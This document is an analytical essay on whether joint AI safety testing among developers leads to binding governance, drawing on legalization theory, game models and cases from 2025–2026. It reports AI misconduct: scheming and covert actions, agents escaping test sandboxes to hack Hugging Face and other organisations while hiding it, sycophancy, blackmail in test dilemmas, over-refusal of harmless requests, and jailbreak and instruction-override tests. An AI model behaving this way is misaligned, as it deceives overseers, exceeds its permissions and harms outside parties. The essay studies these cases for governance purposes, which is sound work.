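# Does joint safety testing among AI developers lead to binding governance?

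## What joint safety testing is and what makes a rule binding

In joint safety testing, two or more organisations share AI models, test methods, staff or results to learn what a model can do, how it tends to behave and whether its safeguards work. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, have tested one another's systems, opened their own to outside evaluators and given government institutes access before release. Most of this testing depends on the developers' consent. The question is whether it leads to binding governance. A rule is binding if developers have a duty to follow it, someone else checks that they do, and those who break it face a consequence they cannot refuse.

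People close to the field disagree about whether joint safety testing leads to binding governance, partly because the same events support opposite readings. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on independent audits and internal controls, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord can be read as turning some companies' practice into a shared duty, or as a promise that lets them avoid a law. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* reports both views. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of company leaders. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that security laws would punish companies for neglect. Safety advocates reply that such laws take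 effect only after the damage.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that companies can almost dictate terms to their evaluators, and that only a legal mandate would change this. On his view, more of the current cooperation would not by itself produce independent checks.

### Evaluations and the four forms of joint testing

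An evaluation is a structured test of a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards. Researchers usually give the model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. The results can lead a developer to add safeguards, disclose a problem or postpone a release.

Testers have to make many decisions before they can measure a risk. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a study with Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, of scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. As a proxy for scheming, the researchers counted "covert actions", which they defined as the deliberate withholding or distortion of information relevant to a task. They found them in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI then trained versions of two of its models to read and reason about a set of anti-scheming principles before acting,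 and the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other. Rare but serious failures remained, and OpenAI cautioned that the models' growing ability to recognise a test may have distorted the results. A rule requiring "a test for scheming" would have to define scheming, choose the scenarios, set a tolerable rate and specify how to handle models that recognise they are being tested.

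Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings tested. He still thought the findings could be very meaningful.

Joint testing takes four forms:

- A developer tests another developer's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with each other's in 2025.
- A developer works with an independent evaluator, as OpenAI did with Apollo Research.
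- A developer gives a government institute access to its models, as Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to do in the United States in May 2026.
- Two government institutes test a model together, as the British and American institutes did with an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024.

Besides Apollo Research, the most prominent independent evaluator is METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out substantial tasks on their own, including dangerous ones. The British government runs the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. According to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*, developers often give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed so that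 its staff can test for national security risks, and CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work together on safety.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

Rules can be more or less binding. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), a paper from political science and law, grades them by three properties.

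Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds those it addresses, so that others can judge their conduct by legal procedures and argument. It ranges from an unconditional duty to an explicit statement that nobody intends to be bound. Precision is how clearly the rule specifies the conduct it requires, allows or forbids. It ranges from rules that leave only narrow questions of interpretation to rules so vague that nobody can determine whether conduct complies. Delegation is the extent to which the parties authorize third parties to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and possibly make further rules. It ranges from courts that can issue binding decisions to plain bargaining between the parties.

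Obligation, precision and delegation can vary separately. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a declaration on security and cooperation in Europe, is moderately precise and explicitly not binding. The Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute, is vague, but Abbott and colleagues count the combination of loose wording and strong courts as nearly equal to full legalisation, because judges' rulings build up a body of precedent on what the general words mean.

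Vagueness does more harm where no such authority exists. Abbott and colleagues observe that in international affairs, the actors an imprecise norm is meant to govern are most often the ones who interpret it. A developer is in the same position if it promises "appropriate" testing and alone decides what that means. Drafters can also weaken an obligation while still making it look like a duty, by writing that a party shall "endeavour" to act or by adding an escape clause for extraordinary events.

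The scale does not measure strictness or compliance. A non-binding declaration may have the same content as a statute, and a company may keep a demanding promise while breaking a weak law. The scale also does not require punishment for a rule to count as law, because Abbott and colleagues wrote mainly about states, which have no central enforcer above them. Companies are subject to courts and regulators, so it is fair to add a test for AI developers that considers the consequences of a breach.

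### One sentence in five forms

Take the sentence "developers test models for cyber risk before release". The table rewrites it in five ways, with wording invented for illustration.

| Form | The sentence rewritten | Who has a duty | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared method | "These hacking tasks, scored in this way, measure cyber risk before release." | Nobody | Anyone able to repeat the test | Nothing, beyond results that others cannot compare |
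| Public pledge | "We will test our models for cyber risk before release." | The company, by its own word | The press, researchers and anyone the company admits | Reputation; the company may also withdraw the pledge |
| Contract term | "The developer shall give the evaluator 20 business days with the model before release, to test it for cyber risk." | The parties to the contract | The other party, then a court or arbitrator | Damages or the end of the contract, if the other party presses its claim |
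| Technical standard | "A conforming pre-release cyber test includes at least these tasks, this level of access and this form of report." | Nobody, until a company claims to conform or a contract or law requires it | An auditor or certifying body | Loss of the certificate or of the right to claim conformity |
| Statute | "No developer may release a model above this threshold without a cyber test; the regulator may inspect the test and impose fines." | Every developer within the law's scope | A regulator and the courts | A fine or an order, whether or not the developer agrees |

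Obligation, precision and delegation do not increase together along this order, which follows the usual account of how a practice becomes law. For example, a shared method can be more precise than a statute. A contract carries more obligation than a technical standard, which Abbott and colleagues rate high on precision but low on obligation and delegation.

A pledge typically scores low on all three, and signatories can make it more precise without making it more enforceable. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes that the White House accord carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish audit results. In December 2026 the signatories accepted deadlines for hiring an auditor and setting minimum internal standards, according to a White House statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026),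 a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. If the report is accurate, the deadlines made the pledge more precise, because outsiders can now tell when one has passed. The signatories still face no stated legal consequence for missing one.

Contracts can rate highly on all three properties, but only for those who sign, and they bind the evaluator too. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI for a pilot review in the summer of 2026. A Reuters report carried by CNA says that they agreed to publish only a broad summary and gave OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information. Apollo Research later obtained a narrower redaction clause, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. It lets OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The public has no claim under either agreement if a party breaks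 it.

The case of SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, shows what can happen when nobody has a duty to follow a standard. Several evaluation organisations have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary list of minimum operating conditions for their work, under which an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR reports that OpenAI and SecureBio agreed on five for OpenAI's Astra model. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and in the end received four. Because the standard was precise, SecureBio could measure the shortfall, and it published it, but AEF-1 gave nobody the power to hold back the release until the evaluators had finished.

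A statute can supply that power. Abbott and colleagues use as their model of hard law an act of Congress that caps emissions of a pollutant. It binds everyone in the country, its requirement is unambiguous, and agencies and courts fill in its details and enforce it. No equivalent existed for outside testing of AI when NPR examined the issue in the autumn of 2026. The European Union's AI Act recommended, but did not require, that large developers use third-party evaluators.

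The scale does not imply that rules become more legalised over time. Abbott and colleagues take no position on whether they tend to, and their examples differ. States agreed on a binding but vague convention to protect the ozone layer in 1985 and added the far more precise Montreal Protocol two years later. The rules on whaling stayed at about the same level of legalisation while their substance changed, and the move from fixed to floating exchange rates reduced legalisation.

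### The agent incidents of 2026

Many of the later steps towards rules respond to accidents during safety testing. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking abilities of several models with reduced safeguards. The models ran as agents, acting over many steps without a person directing each one. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that they escaped the environment built to isolate them, reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a widely used AI platform, where they downloaded private code. Around 700 agents took part, according to *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* (Hindustan Times, 2026). OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, informed Hugging Face the next day and made the incident public on 21 July. OpenAI said the breach had not affected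 its customers' data, its products or its services.

In an update to that disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said that it was working with METR and Redwood Research on an outside assessment of the models' behaviour. The two groups published their 91-page assessment in August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked these independent reviewers to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period ended six days before OpenAI detected the activity, so it excluded the company's detection and response.

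After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its own tests. On 30 July it disclosed that in three of 141,006 test runs its Claude models had reached the internet and broken into the systems of outside organisations, the first in April. *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reports that neither Anthropic nor the organisations had noticed. A security firm, Irregular, supplied the test environments, and Anthropic blamed the failure on a misunderstanding between the two companies about whether the environments had internet access. The collaboration itself created risk because the companies held different beliefs about a basic safety condition of a test they shared. A precise standard for test environments might have exposed the mismatch earlier if someone had checked that the environments met it.

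In May 2026 METR published its Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models and a large amount of non-public information. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including by escaping test environments and hiding what they had done. After the July breach, METR called on companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones.

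Joint testing had therefore documented the pattern about two months before the break-in at Hugging Face. But O'Neill and Ghaffary connect politicians' calls for federal guardrails with the break-ins, and in the same week more than 1,100 employees of AI firms petitioned the US government to support a mechanism for deliberately pacing AI development. A law passed after July 2026 could use test methods from joint testing and still have passed because of the accident.

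## Why shared testing could lead to rules or take their place

There are three rival accounts of how joint testing relates to binding rules, and how much credit testing would deserve for a law depends on which is right. Testing may lead to rules, because people who measure a risk together come to agree on it and then write the agreement down. Testing may replace rules, because the public has less reason to demand a law when it sees companies checking one another. Or accidents and politics may cause both, so that testing and rules increase over the same years without either causing the other.

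The accounts lead to different predictions. If testing causes rules, joint tests should come first and influence the wording of later rules, even without an accident in between. If testing replaces rules, companies should offer more of it when a law looks likely, and support for the law should then fade. If accidents and politics cause both testing and rules, an accident or a change of government should come first, and rules should follow even where nobody had tested together. Most of the theory behind these predictions comes from research on states and on polluting companies, so it applies to AI developers only by analogy.

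### From shared measurements to shared rules

In the 1950s the political scientist Ernst Haas studied six European countries that had put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. He used "spillover" to describe how cooperation in one technical field creates pressure to cooperate in neighbouring ones. A common market in steel works badly, for example, if each country still sets its own discriminatory transport rates. Groups that gain from the common arrangement then press for more of it.

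In AI, sharing a test would create pressure to cooperate on whatever the test depends on. Two developers that want to compare their models' hacking abilities need to use the same tasks. Those tasks have to run in a sealed environment, someone has to confirm that it is sealed, and someone has to be told when it fails. The misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular was about whether the environments were sealed.

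The record of technical cooperation between governments gives this view little support. Peter Haas's *Introduction* (1992) to a journal issue on experts and international policy reviews early studies, which found that governments were no more willing to give up autonomy over technical matters than over security, and became less willing as they noticed the political drawbacks. Parties that share a problem may therefore need a common rule but still be unwilling to accept one.

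Peter Haas looks instead at the people who supply the knowledge. He defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values that motivate them to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, criteria for judging whether claims are valid, and practices for addressing the problem. An interest group may share the values but not the causal beliefs, and a profession may share methods without agreeing on what ought to happen. If new findings undermined an epistemic community's causal beliefs, its members would withdraw from the policy debate, whereas an interest group would carry on.

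Such a community gains influence when officials cannot estimate the consequences of a problem and ask for advice. The experts explain causes and effects, rule out some options and sometimes help officials identify their own interests. If the experts also take posts in ministries, regulators and international secretariats, their view becomes part of how those bodies work and can outlast the balance of power that first favoured it. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) credits an American community of this kind with a key role in the shared thinking behind nuclear arms control. That community consisted of several factions with common ground against their rivals. AI evaluators could therefore have influence without agreeing on everything, but they would need some agreement on what makes a test valid, which is harder to reach when models can detect that they are being tested.

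One worry is that many evaluators work for developers or depend on them for access. Haas mentions corporate atmospheric scientists who stuck to their scientific beliefs against their company's immediate economic needs, so such independence is at least possible. He also acknowledges that expert influence has limits. When evidence is ambiguous and experts split into camps, politics tends to settle the matter. Some leaders ask for advice only to justify a policy they have already chosen, and can blame the experts if it fails. Agreement among experts can even remove the case for a rule. For international commodity arrangements, a consensus emerged that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and efforts to coordinate policy collapsed. Shared testing that found a risk to be small could reasonably have the same effect.

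The evidence for the theory is fairly narrow. Cross (2013) observes in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most of the research had consisted of single case studies of groups of scientists. One successful case does not show what officials would have done without the experts.

Expert agreement still has to take some legal form. In *Pathways to International Cooperation*, Abbott and Snidal (2004) write that states sometimes jump straight to a high level of cooperation, but more often pass through intermediate steps such as a non-binding declaration, a vague undertaking or an agreement among a few countries. They can then extend the content of the agreement, bring in more participants or make it more legalised. Soft law, meaning rules that are weak in obligation, precision or delegation, is easier to agree on and infringes less on sovereignty. It also helps parties with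 different interests to compromise and gives them ways to deal with uncertainty, which matters for AI testing because the methods are still changing.

Shared testing could lead to binding rules in steps. Developers would first share a test method, then pledge to use it, and a legislature would later require it. They could also stop at any step. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard Vs. Soft Law*, treat hard and soft law as able to work against each other as well as complement each other.

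### Two developers and two kinds of agreement

A small game with illustrative numbers shows why developers might easily take the early steps toward binding governance and then get stuck. Suppose two developers choose between test methods A and B. Each gets 2 if they choose the same method, because outsiders can then compare their results, and 0 if they choose differently. This is a coordination game. The developers may argue about which method to adopt, since each might prefer its own, but once they settle on one, neither gains by switching, so the agreement needs no outside enforcement. *International "Standards" and International Governance* (Abbott, 2000) makes the broader point that different standard-setting problems lead to different governance arrangements.

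Now suppose the tests show that both developers' new models are unsafe, and each developer must decide whether to delay its release. In each cell, the first number is the payoff to the developer named on the left, and the second is the payoff to its rival.

| | Rival delays | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Developer delays | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Developer releases | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A developer does better by releasing, whatever the rival does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival delays, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival releases. Both developers therefore release and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had delayed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

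Suppose a developer that releases an unsafe model faces a penalty *f* if someone detects the breach and can prove it, which happens with probability *p*. The expected penalty is *pf*. If the rival delays, a developer gets 5 − *pf* by releasing and 3 by delaying, so delay is better once *pf* exceeds 2. If the rival releases, the developer gets 1 − *pf* by releasing and 0 by delaying, so delay is better once *pf* exceeds 1. When *pf* is above 2, delay is therefore the best choice whatever the rival does. When *pf* is between 1 and 2, each developer does best by doing the opposite of the other, so in either stable outcome one of them releases alone.

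Shared testing raises *p*, the chance of detection. If *p* goes from 0.2 to 0.5, the penalty needed falls from just over 10 to just over 4. A legislature may be able to pass the smaller penalty even if it could never have passed the larger one, which is one way testing could help bring about a law. But if the penalty *f* is zero, so is *pf*, and no amount of testing changes the choice.

The penalty in the game could be lost business instead of a fine, since customers might leave a developer caught releasing an unsafe model. The legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes argue that a high probability of discovery deters violations even without sanctions, because it reduces the violator's expected gain. A rival can also retaliate if the two developers face the same choice repeatedly. A developer that releases alone gains 2 once, but it loses 2 in every later round in which the rival responds by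 releasing too. Two such rounds outweigh the gain unless the developer cares little about the future.

All these penalties require someone to react to violations. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) gives the example of the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s. Japan systematically broke its limits on warships, and one of its cruisers exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. The United States missed most of the violations, and domestic politics restrained its response to those officials knew of or suspected.

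Limits on oil pollution from tankers worked better once detection and penalties improved together. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, but discharges far exceeded the limit. It then began to require separate ballast tanks, and ports could turn away or detain ships without the right certificate. According to research that Downs and colleagues cite, a day in detention cost an operator about $20,000, much more than a typical fine, and compliance with the equipment rule became almost perfect.

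Testing could also change the payoffs directly. Suppose it showed that an unsafe release would damage the developer's own business, so that releasing alone was worth 2 instead of 5. Each developer would then do best to delay if its rival delayed, but still do best to release if its rival released, so each would need some assurance that the other would wait. Downs and colleagues concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined, but they caution that policymakers know little about how to bring about such changes.

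### Why high compliance can mean little

Developers that agree on test methods will probably keep the agreement, and an observer could conclude from this that AI governance does not need penalties. Downs and colleagues criticise a similar inference about treaties. Scholars whom they call the managerial school, including the Chayeses, had found that states mostly comply with treaties, for reasons that have little to do with enforcement. These scholars usually attribute noncompliance to vague wording, lack of capacity or social and economic changes beyond a state's control.

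Downs and colleagues largely accept the finding about compliance but point out that states choose which treaties to sign. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She finds that they make about as many mistakes in concert as orchestras in a district that made no cuts, and decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have chosen easier music.

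The difficulty of the music corresponds to the depth of cooperation, meaning how far an agreement makes the parties depart from what they would have done without it. Where each party gains by cheating, a deeper agreement makes cheating more tempting and needs a larger punishment to deter it. Downs and colleagues model two states that would each set tariffs of 100 percent if they did not cooperate. A punishment lasting two periods can sustain a 5 percent reduction, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a reduction of more than about 37 percent.

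Some arms control agreements have been shallow. The interim agreement from the first round of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze the number of American and Soviet intercontinental missile launchers at roughly the existing level, and the treaty from the second round allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. In trade, by contrast, rules and enforcement became stronger together. When the World Trade Organization introduced more demanding rules, it also stopped parties to a dispute from blocking rulings and made authorisation of retaliation automatic unless the members unanimously rejected it.

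Some apparent successes of expert influence look weaker by this measure. Peter Haas's collection includes the protection of the ozone layer, yet Downs and colleagues cite research suggesting that the Montreal Protocol codified reductions that polluters were already prepared to make. They are harsher about the Mediterranean Plan, an agreement against marine pollution that many people considered a model of what experts can achieve. Its members reached consensus by leaving out any meaningful restriction on dumping and any means of enforcement, and pollution increased.

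A developer that promises to run tests it already runs will have a perfect compliance record. Judging the promise requires knowing whether it ever led the developer to postpone or narrow a release, or to pay for a safeguard it would otherwise have skipped. This is hard to establish from outside, and Downs and colleagues admit that their estimates of depth are crude. A shallow agreement can still be useful, because comparable test results have value even if no developer was ever tempted to abandon the method.

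### Pledges that stop a law

Shallow agreements become a bigger problem if they reduce the demand for deeper ones. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how this can happen. Consumers who want a law face costs in campaigning for it, and companies can deter them through voluntary restraint. The companies invest more than they otherwise would in things consumers want, which leaves consumers with less to gain from a campaign.

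In a hypothetical case, a law that requires outside testing is worth 10 to the public, and winning it costs 6 in organising, expert advice and lobbying. The campaign is worth running because the net gain is 4. Companies then pledge voluntary testing that supplies 5 of the 10. The law would now add only 5, less than the cost of winning it, so the campaign stops.

The public may even be better off, because it gets 5 from the pledge and would have kept only 4 after paying for the campaign. The working-paper version of *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* gives conditions under which self-regulation leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off, including the costs of influencing policy. In the example, though, the public benefits only if the pledge lasts. If the companies drop it after the campaigners have disbanded, the public has neither the pledge nor the law.

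Shared testing can make campaigning for the law either less or more worthwhile. As part of the pledge, it may supply some of the protection that the law would have provided, leaving less to gain from the law. It may also make the law easier to win, because campaigners no longer have to design a test or prove that one is feasible. If the effort needed to win falls from 6 to 4, the remaining gain of 5 is worth pursuing and the campaign resumes.

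The companies might respond by offering a stronger pledge. When the campaign cost 6, any pledge worth more than 4 was enough to stop it, but at a cost of 4 they would need one worth more than 6. Testing would then have improved the pledge without producing a law, and someone who counted only statutes would miss that improvement.

The model has some empirical support. Maxwell and colleagues measure the threat of regulation by membership in conservation groups, and find that a greater threat led firms to release fewer toxic chemicals. This fits the idea that firms cut pollution to prevent a law, but firms that expected the law to pass anyway would also have had a reason to start cutting early.

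Companies volunteer for other reasons too. Innes and Sam (2008) mention possible motives such as avoiding liability, deterring boycotts and attracting fewer inspections. A company may also want stricter standards because they raise its rivals' costs. An AI developer with an expensive testing programme could support a testing law for this reason. Lyon, in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, also considers the possibility that pollution is a sign of waste and that firms save money by reducing it. Joint testing could likewise pay for itself by finding faults before customers do, in which case its growth would be weak evidence that a law was coming.

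### Accidents and politics as a common cause

If a country has a weak pledge instead of a law, that does not prove the pledge prevented a law. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) models a government that may turn to voluntary agreements because political opposition has made environmental taxes infeasible. The government then offers modest technical help and good publicity to firms that reach certain goals. An AI pledge signed under a government that opposes regulation could have the same explanation, in which case there would be no law even without the pledge.

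Accidents can lead to both more testing and new legislation. Peter Haas observes that officials do not always recognise how little they understand, and that it often takes a crisis or shock to make them break their habits and consult experts. After a shock, leaders may not know who their allies are or which policy would help them stay in power, and established procedures may stop working. The same accident can then bring funding for testing, attention for testers, and a new law.

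Earlier testing may still shape that law, because officials facing a new problem often use the rules they already have. Haas gives the example of Norway's oil ministry, which in the 1970s applied to offshore rigs the safety regulations it had used for tankers.

Tests can also produce the shock. Haas notes that expert reports sometimes reach the news and put pressure on officials. The break-in at Hugging Face was more unusual because the evaluation itself led to the accident, and the political reaction was to the break-in rather than to the models' scores.

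Experts may lose influence over an issue as it becomes more prominent. According to Haas, researchers found that informal ties between officials of different governments faded as issues became more prominent and turned into high politics. If that applies to AI, evaluators would have the most influence over technical details that few politicians are watching, and less over whether a law passes after a major accident.

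### What evidence would separate the three accounts

Haas recommends measuring expert influence through slow, detailed work. Researchers identify the members of a community, use their early publications and testimony to establish what they believed, and trace their contacts with decision makers. They then look for credible alternatives that the experts' influence ruled out, and for other explanations of what the officials did. They also compare places where the community was and was not active, and the periods before, during and after its activity. For AI testing, the three accounts would lead to different findings.

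| Evidence | If testing causes rules | If testing replaces rules | If accidents and politics cause both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Joint tests come first, and rules follow even without an accident | A bill gains support, companies expand voluntary testing, and the bill stalls | A shock or a change of government comes first, and testing and rules both follow |
| Wording | Rules adopt the evaluators' definitions, tasks and thresholds | No law passes, or it asks only for what companies already do | Rules address the latest accident, whether or not anyone had tested for it |
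| Company lobbying | Companies with strong testing programmes accept a law based on them | Companies cite their programmes as a reason to reject a law | Company positions move with the political climate |
| Places with the same shock but less joint testing | Rules come later or are vaguer | Rules come sooner | Rules are much the same |

Successive drafts of a bill are better evidence of whether testing or an accident led to a law than the order of events. The order is the easiest to establish, but it can mislead because lawmakers may introduce a bill before an accident and pass it afterwards. If the testing requirements were already in the bill and the accident only brought more votes, testing and the accident both contributed to the law. If lawmakers added the requirements after the accident and copied them from an existing test protocol, the accident created the demand for requirements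 that earlier testing had already put into words.

The comparison in the last row is the most informative but also the hardest to make. Governments with and without close ties to evaluators heard about the Hugging Face break-in, so they faced much the same shock. But governments that build testing institutes may already have been more willing to regulate. Researchers would have to compare countries with similar politics, or follow one country before and after its institute began work.

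To show that a pledge replaced a law, researchers would need to know how likely the law was to pass before companies made the pledge. If the law never had enough votes, Lyon's explanation fits better. The case for replacement is stronger if legislators withdrew their support and cited the pledge as the reason, and stronger still if the companies weakened the pledge after the bill failed.

Release decisions would show how strong a developer's commitment is, because delay is the choice each developer has the most reason to avoid in the two-developer game. If a developer postponed a valuable model because an outside test went badly, testing would have changed its behaviour, provided no accident was in the news and no bill was pending. If developers delay only after accidents or under threat of legislation, those pressures are making them wait, though better tests may still help them decide what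 to fix.

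## When developers test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published their results on 27 August. They had already released the models, so no result could have delayed a launch. The exercise is therefore weak evidence on whether testing changes what developers do when safety involves sacrifices, though it is better evidence of what two rivals will share when no law requires it.

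### The exercise of 2025

Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also compared the results with those of its own models. Both have since released much stronger models, so the scores are out of date.

The testers worked through an API, which outside programmers use to send requests to a model. According to Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), each company relaxed some of the safety filters outside the model because they would have interrupted the tests. Anthropic had to leave out tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. The companies exchanged results before publication to reduce the risk of misunderstandings.

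OpenAI (2025) ran four groups of tests. One group checked whether a model follows its standing instructions when a user tries to override them. In one of these tests, the instructions contained a secret password, and Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 all protected it every time.

Another group of tests used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini and were most vulnerable to harmful requests rephrased as questions about the past. But when OpenAI's researchers read a large sample of the failures, they concluded that most of the gap came from the automatic grader, which tended to mark tactful refusals as failures.

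In tests of factual accuracy without web access, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far less often, and gave more correct answers and more false ones.

To test for scheming, OpenAI ran 13 simulated tasks, designed with Apollo Research, 100 times each. In one, an agent had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and the testers checked whether it broke the promise when the tool would have helped. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning switched on had higher rates. OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models overall, even though it had developed the scenarios to catch scheming in one of its own models.

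Anthropic relied mostly on an automated auditor, a version of Claude that invented situations and held long conversations with the model under test. Another copy of Claude scored about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns for each kind of behaviour, usually with no indication of which model was being tested. When the standing instructions encouraged cooperation, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with plainly harmful requests, such as planning attacks on sporting events or making bombs, and a direct request was usually enough. OpenAI's o3 matched or outperformed Anthropic's best public models on most of these tests, though it wrongly refused harmless requests in about 4% of the conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

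Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user. In the worst cases, a model advised a user with apparent delusions to seek help, then began to encourage the delusions a few turns later. In a separate test using fictional dilemmas, o3 used blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had to modify the test for these two models, so their rates are not comparable with those of the others.

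Both reports warn against precise comparisons. Anthropic, for example, had built its testing software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of conversations, almost certainly because the format was unfamiliar. The Claude models succeeded more often than OpenAI's in a test of covert sabotage, but Bowman and colleagues attribute most of that gap to software that did not preserve the models' hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. If a regulator had set a pass mark on these scores, whether a model passed would have depended partly on whose software ran the test.

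### What the companies changed

OpenAI reported that GPT-5 brought substantial improvements in sycophancy, false statements and resistance to misuse, and it published its first evaluations of sycophancy. But it described Anthropic's findings as broadly in line with work already under way, and it launched GPT-5 in early August, only about a month after the testing ended. The exercise may have confirmed OpenAI's priorities more than it changed them.

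Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1, which it tested after the exercise, improved significantly over Opus 4 on misuse and moderately on sycophancy. The company had also changed the standing instructions in its products to reduce sycophancy. Neither company identified a safeguard that it would have skipped without the other's tests.

The exercise produced no common protocol either. Unlike the players in the coordination game, each company kept its own test methods and ran them with few changes. Anthropic was releasing some of its test materials, including the sabotage test, for others to use, but this work ran alongside the exercise and did not depend on an agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI wrote that more standardised testing software would make future rounds easier, and that independent evaluators and the American and British institutes were especially useful for this.

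Bowman and colleagues welcomed the precedent but predicted that closely coordinated testing would remain a small part of Anthropic's safety evaluations. Such testing takes a lot of organising, and the testers often lack experience with the other company's models. The researchers thought publishing test materials would reach more developers with less effort.

### Anthropic cuts off OpenAI's access

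On 1 August 2025, after the tests ended but before the companies published the results, Anthropic announced that it had revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API. Crouse (2025) reports in *Claude API Controversy* that Anthropic accused OpenAI's technical staff of breaking the terms of service by using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, before GPT-5 launched. The terms prohibit customers from using the models to build competing products, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*.

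OpenAI replied that it was disappointed and that comparing its models with a competitor's was standard industry practice. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, both companies denied any connection with the joint exercise. Anthropic promised to keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

That promise depends on distinguishing safety testing from the development of a rival product, which is hard to do. The American Bazaar reports that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare Claude with its own models in coding, writing and safety. The same connection can serve either purpose, and the company that owns the model has to guess which one applies. Nothing public contradicts the two companies' account that the dispute was unrelated to the exercise. But the dispute showed that a developer can unilaterally withdraw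 a tester's access, and that the tester's only remedy is to complain.

### The contract of 2026

A contract could have removed that weakness, and the companies came close to signing one. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported in September 2026 that they had negotiated over regularly testing each other's models. Other outlets relayed the terms. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, the draft was to be legally binding and would have given each company API access to the other's commercially available models, while barring it from keeping the other's data.

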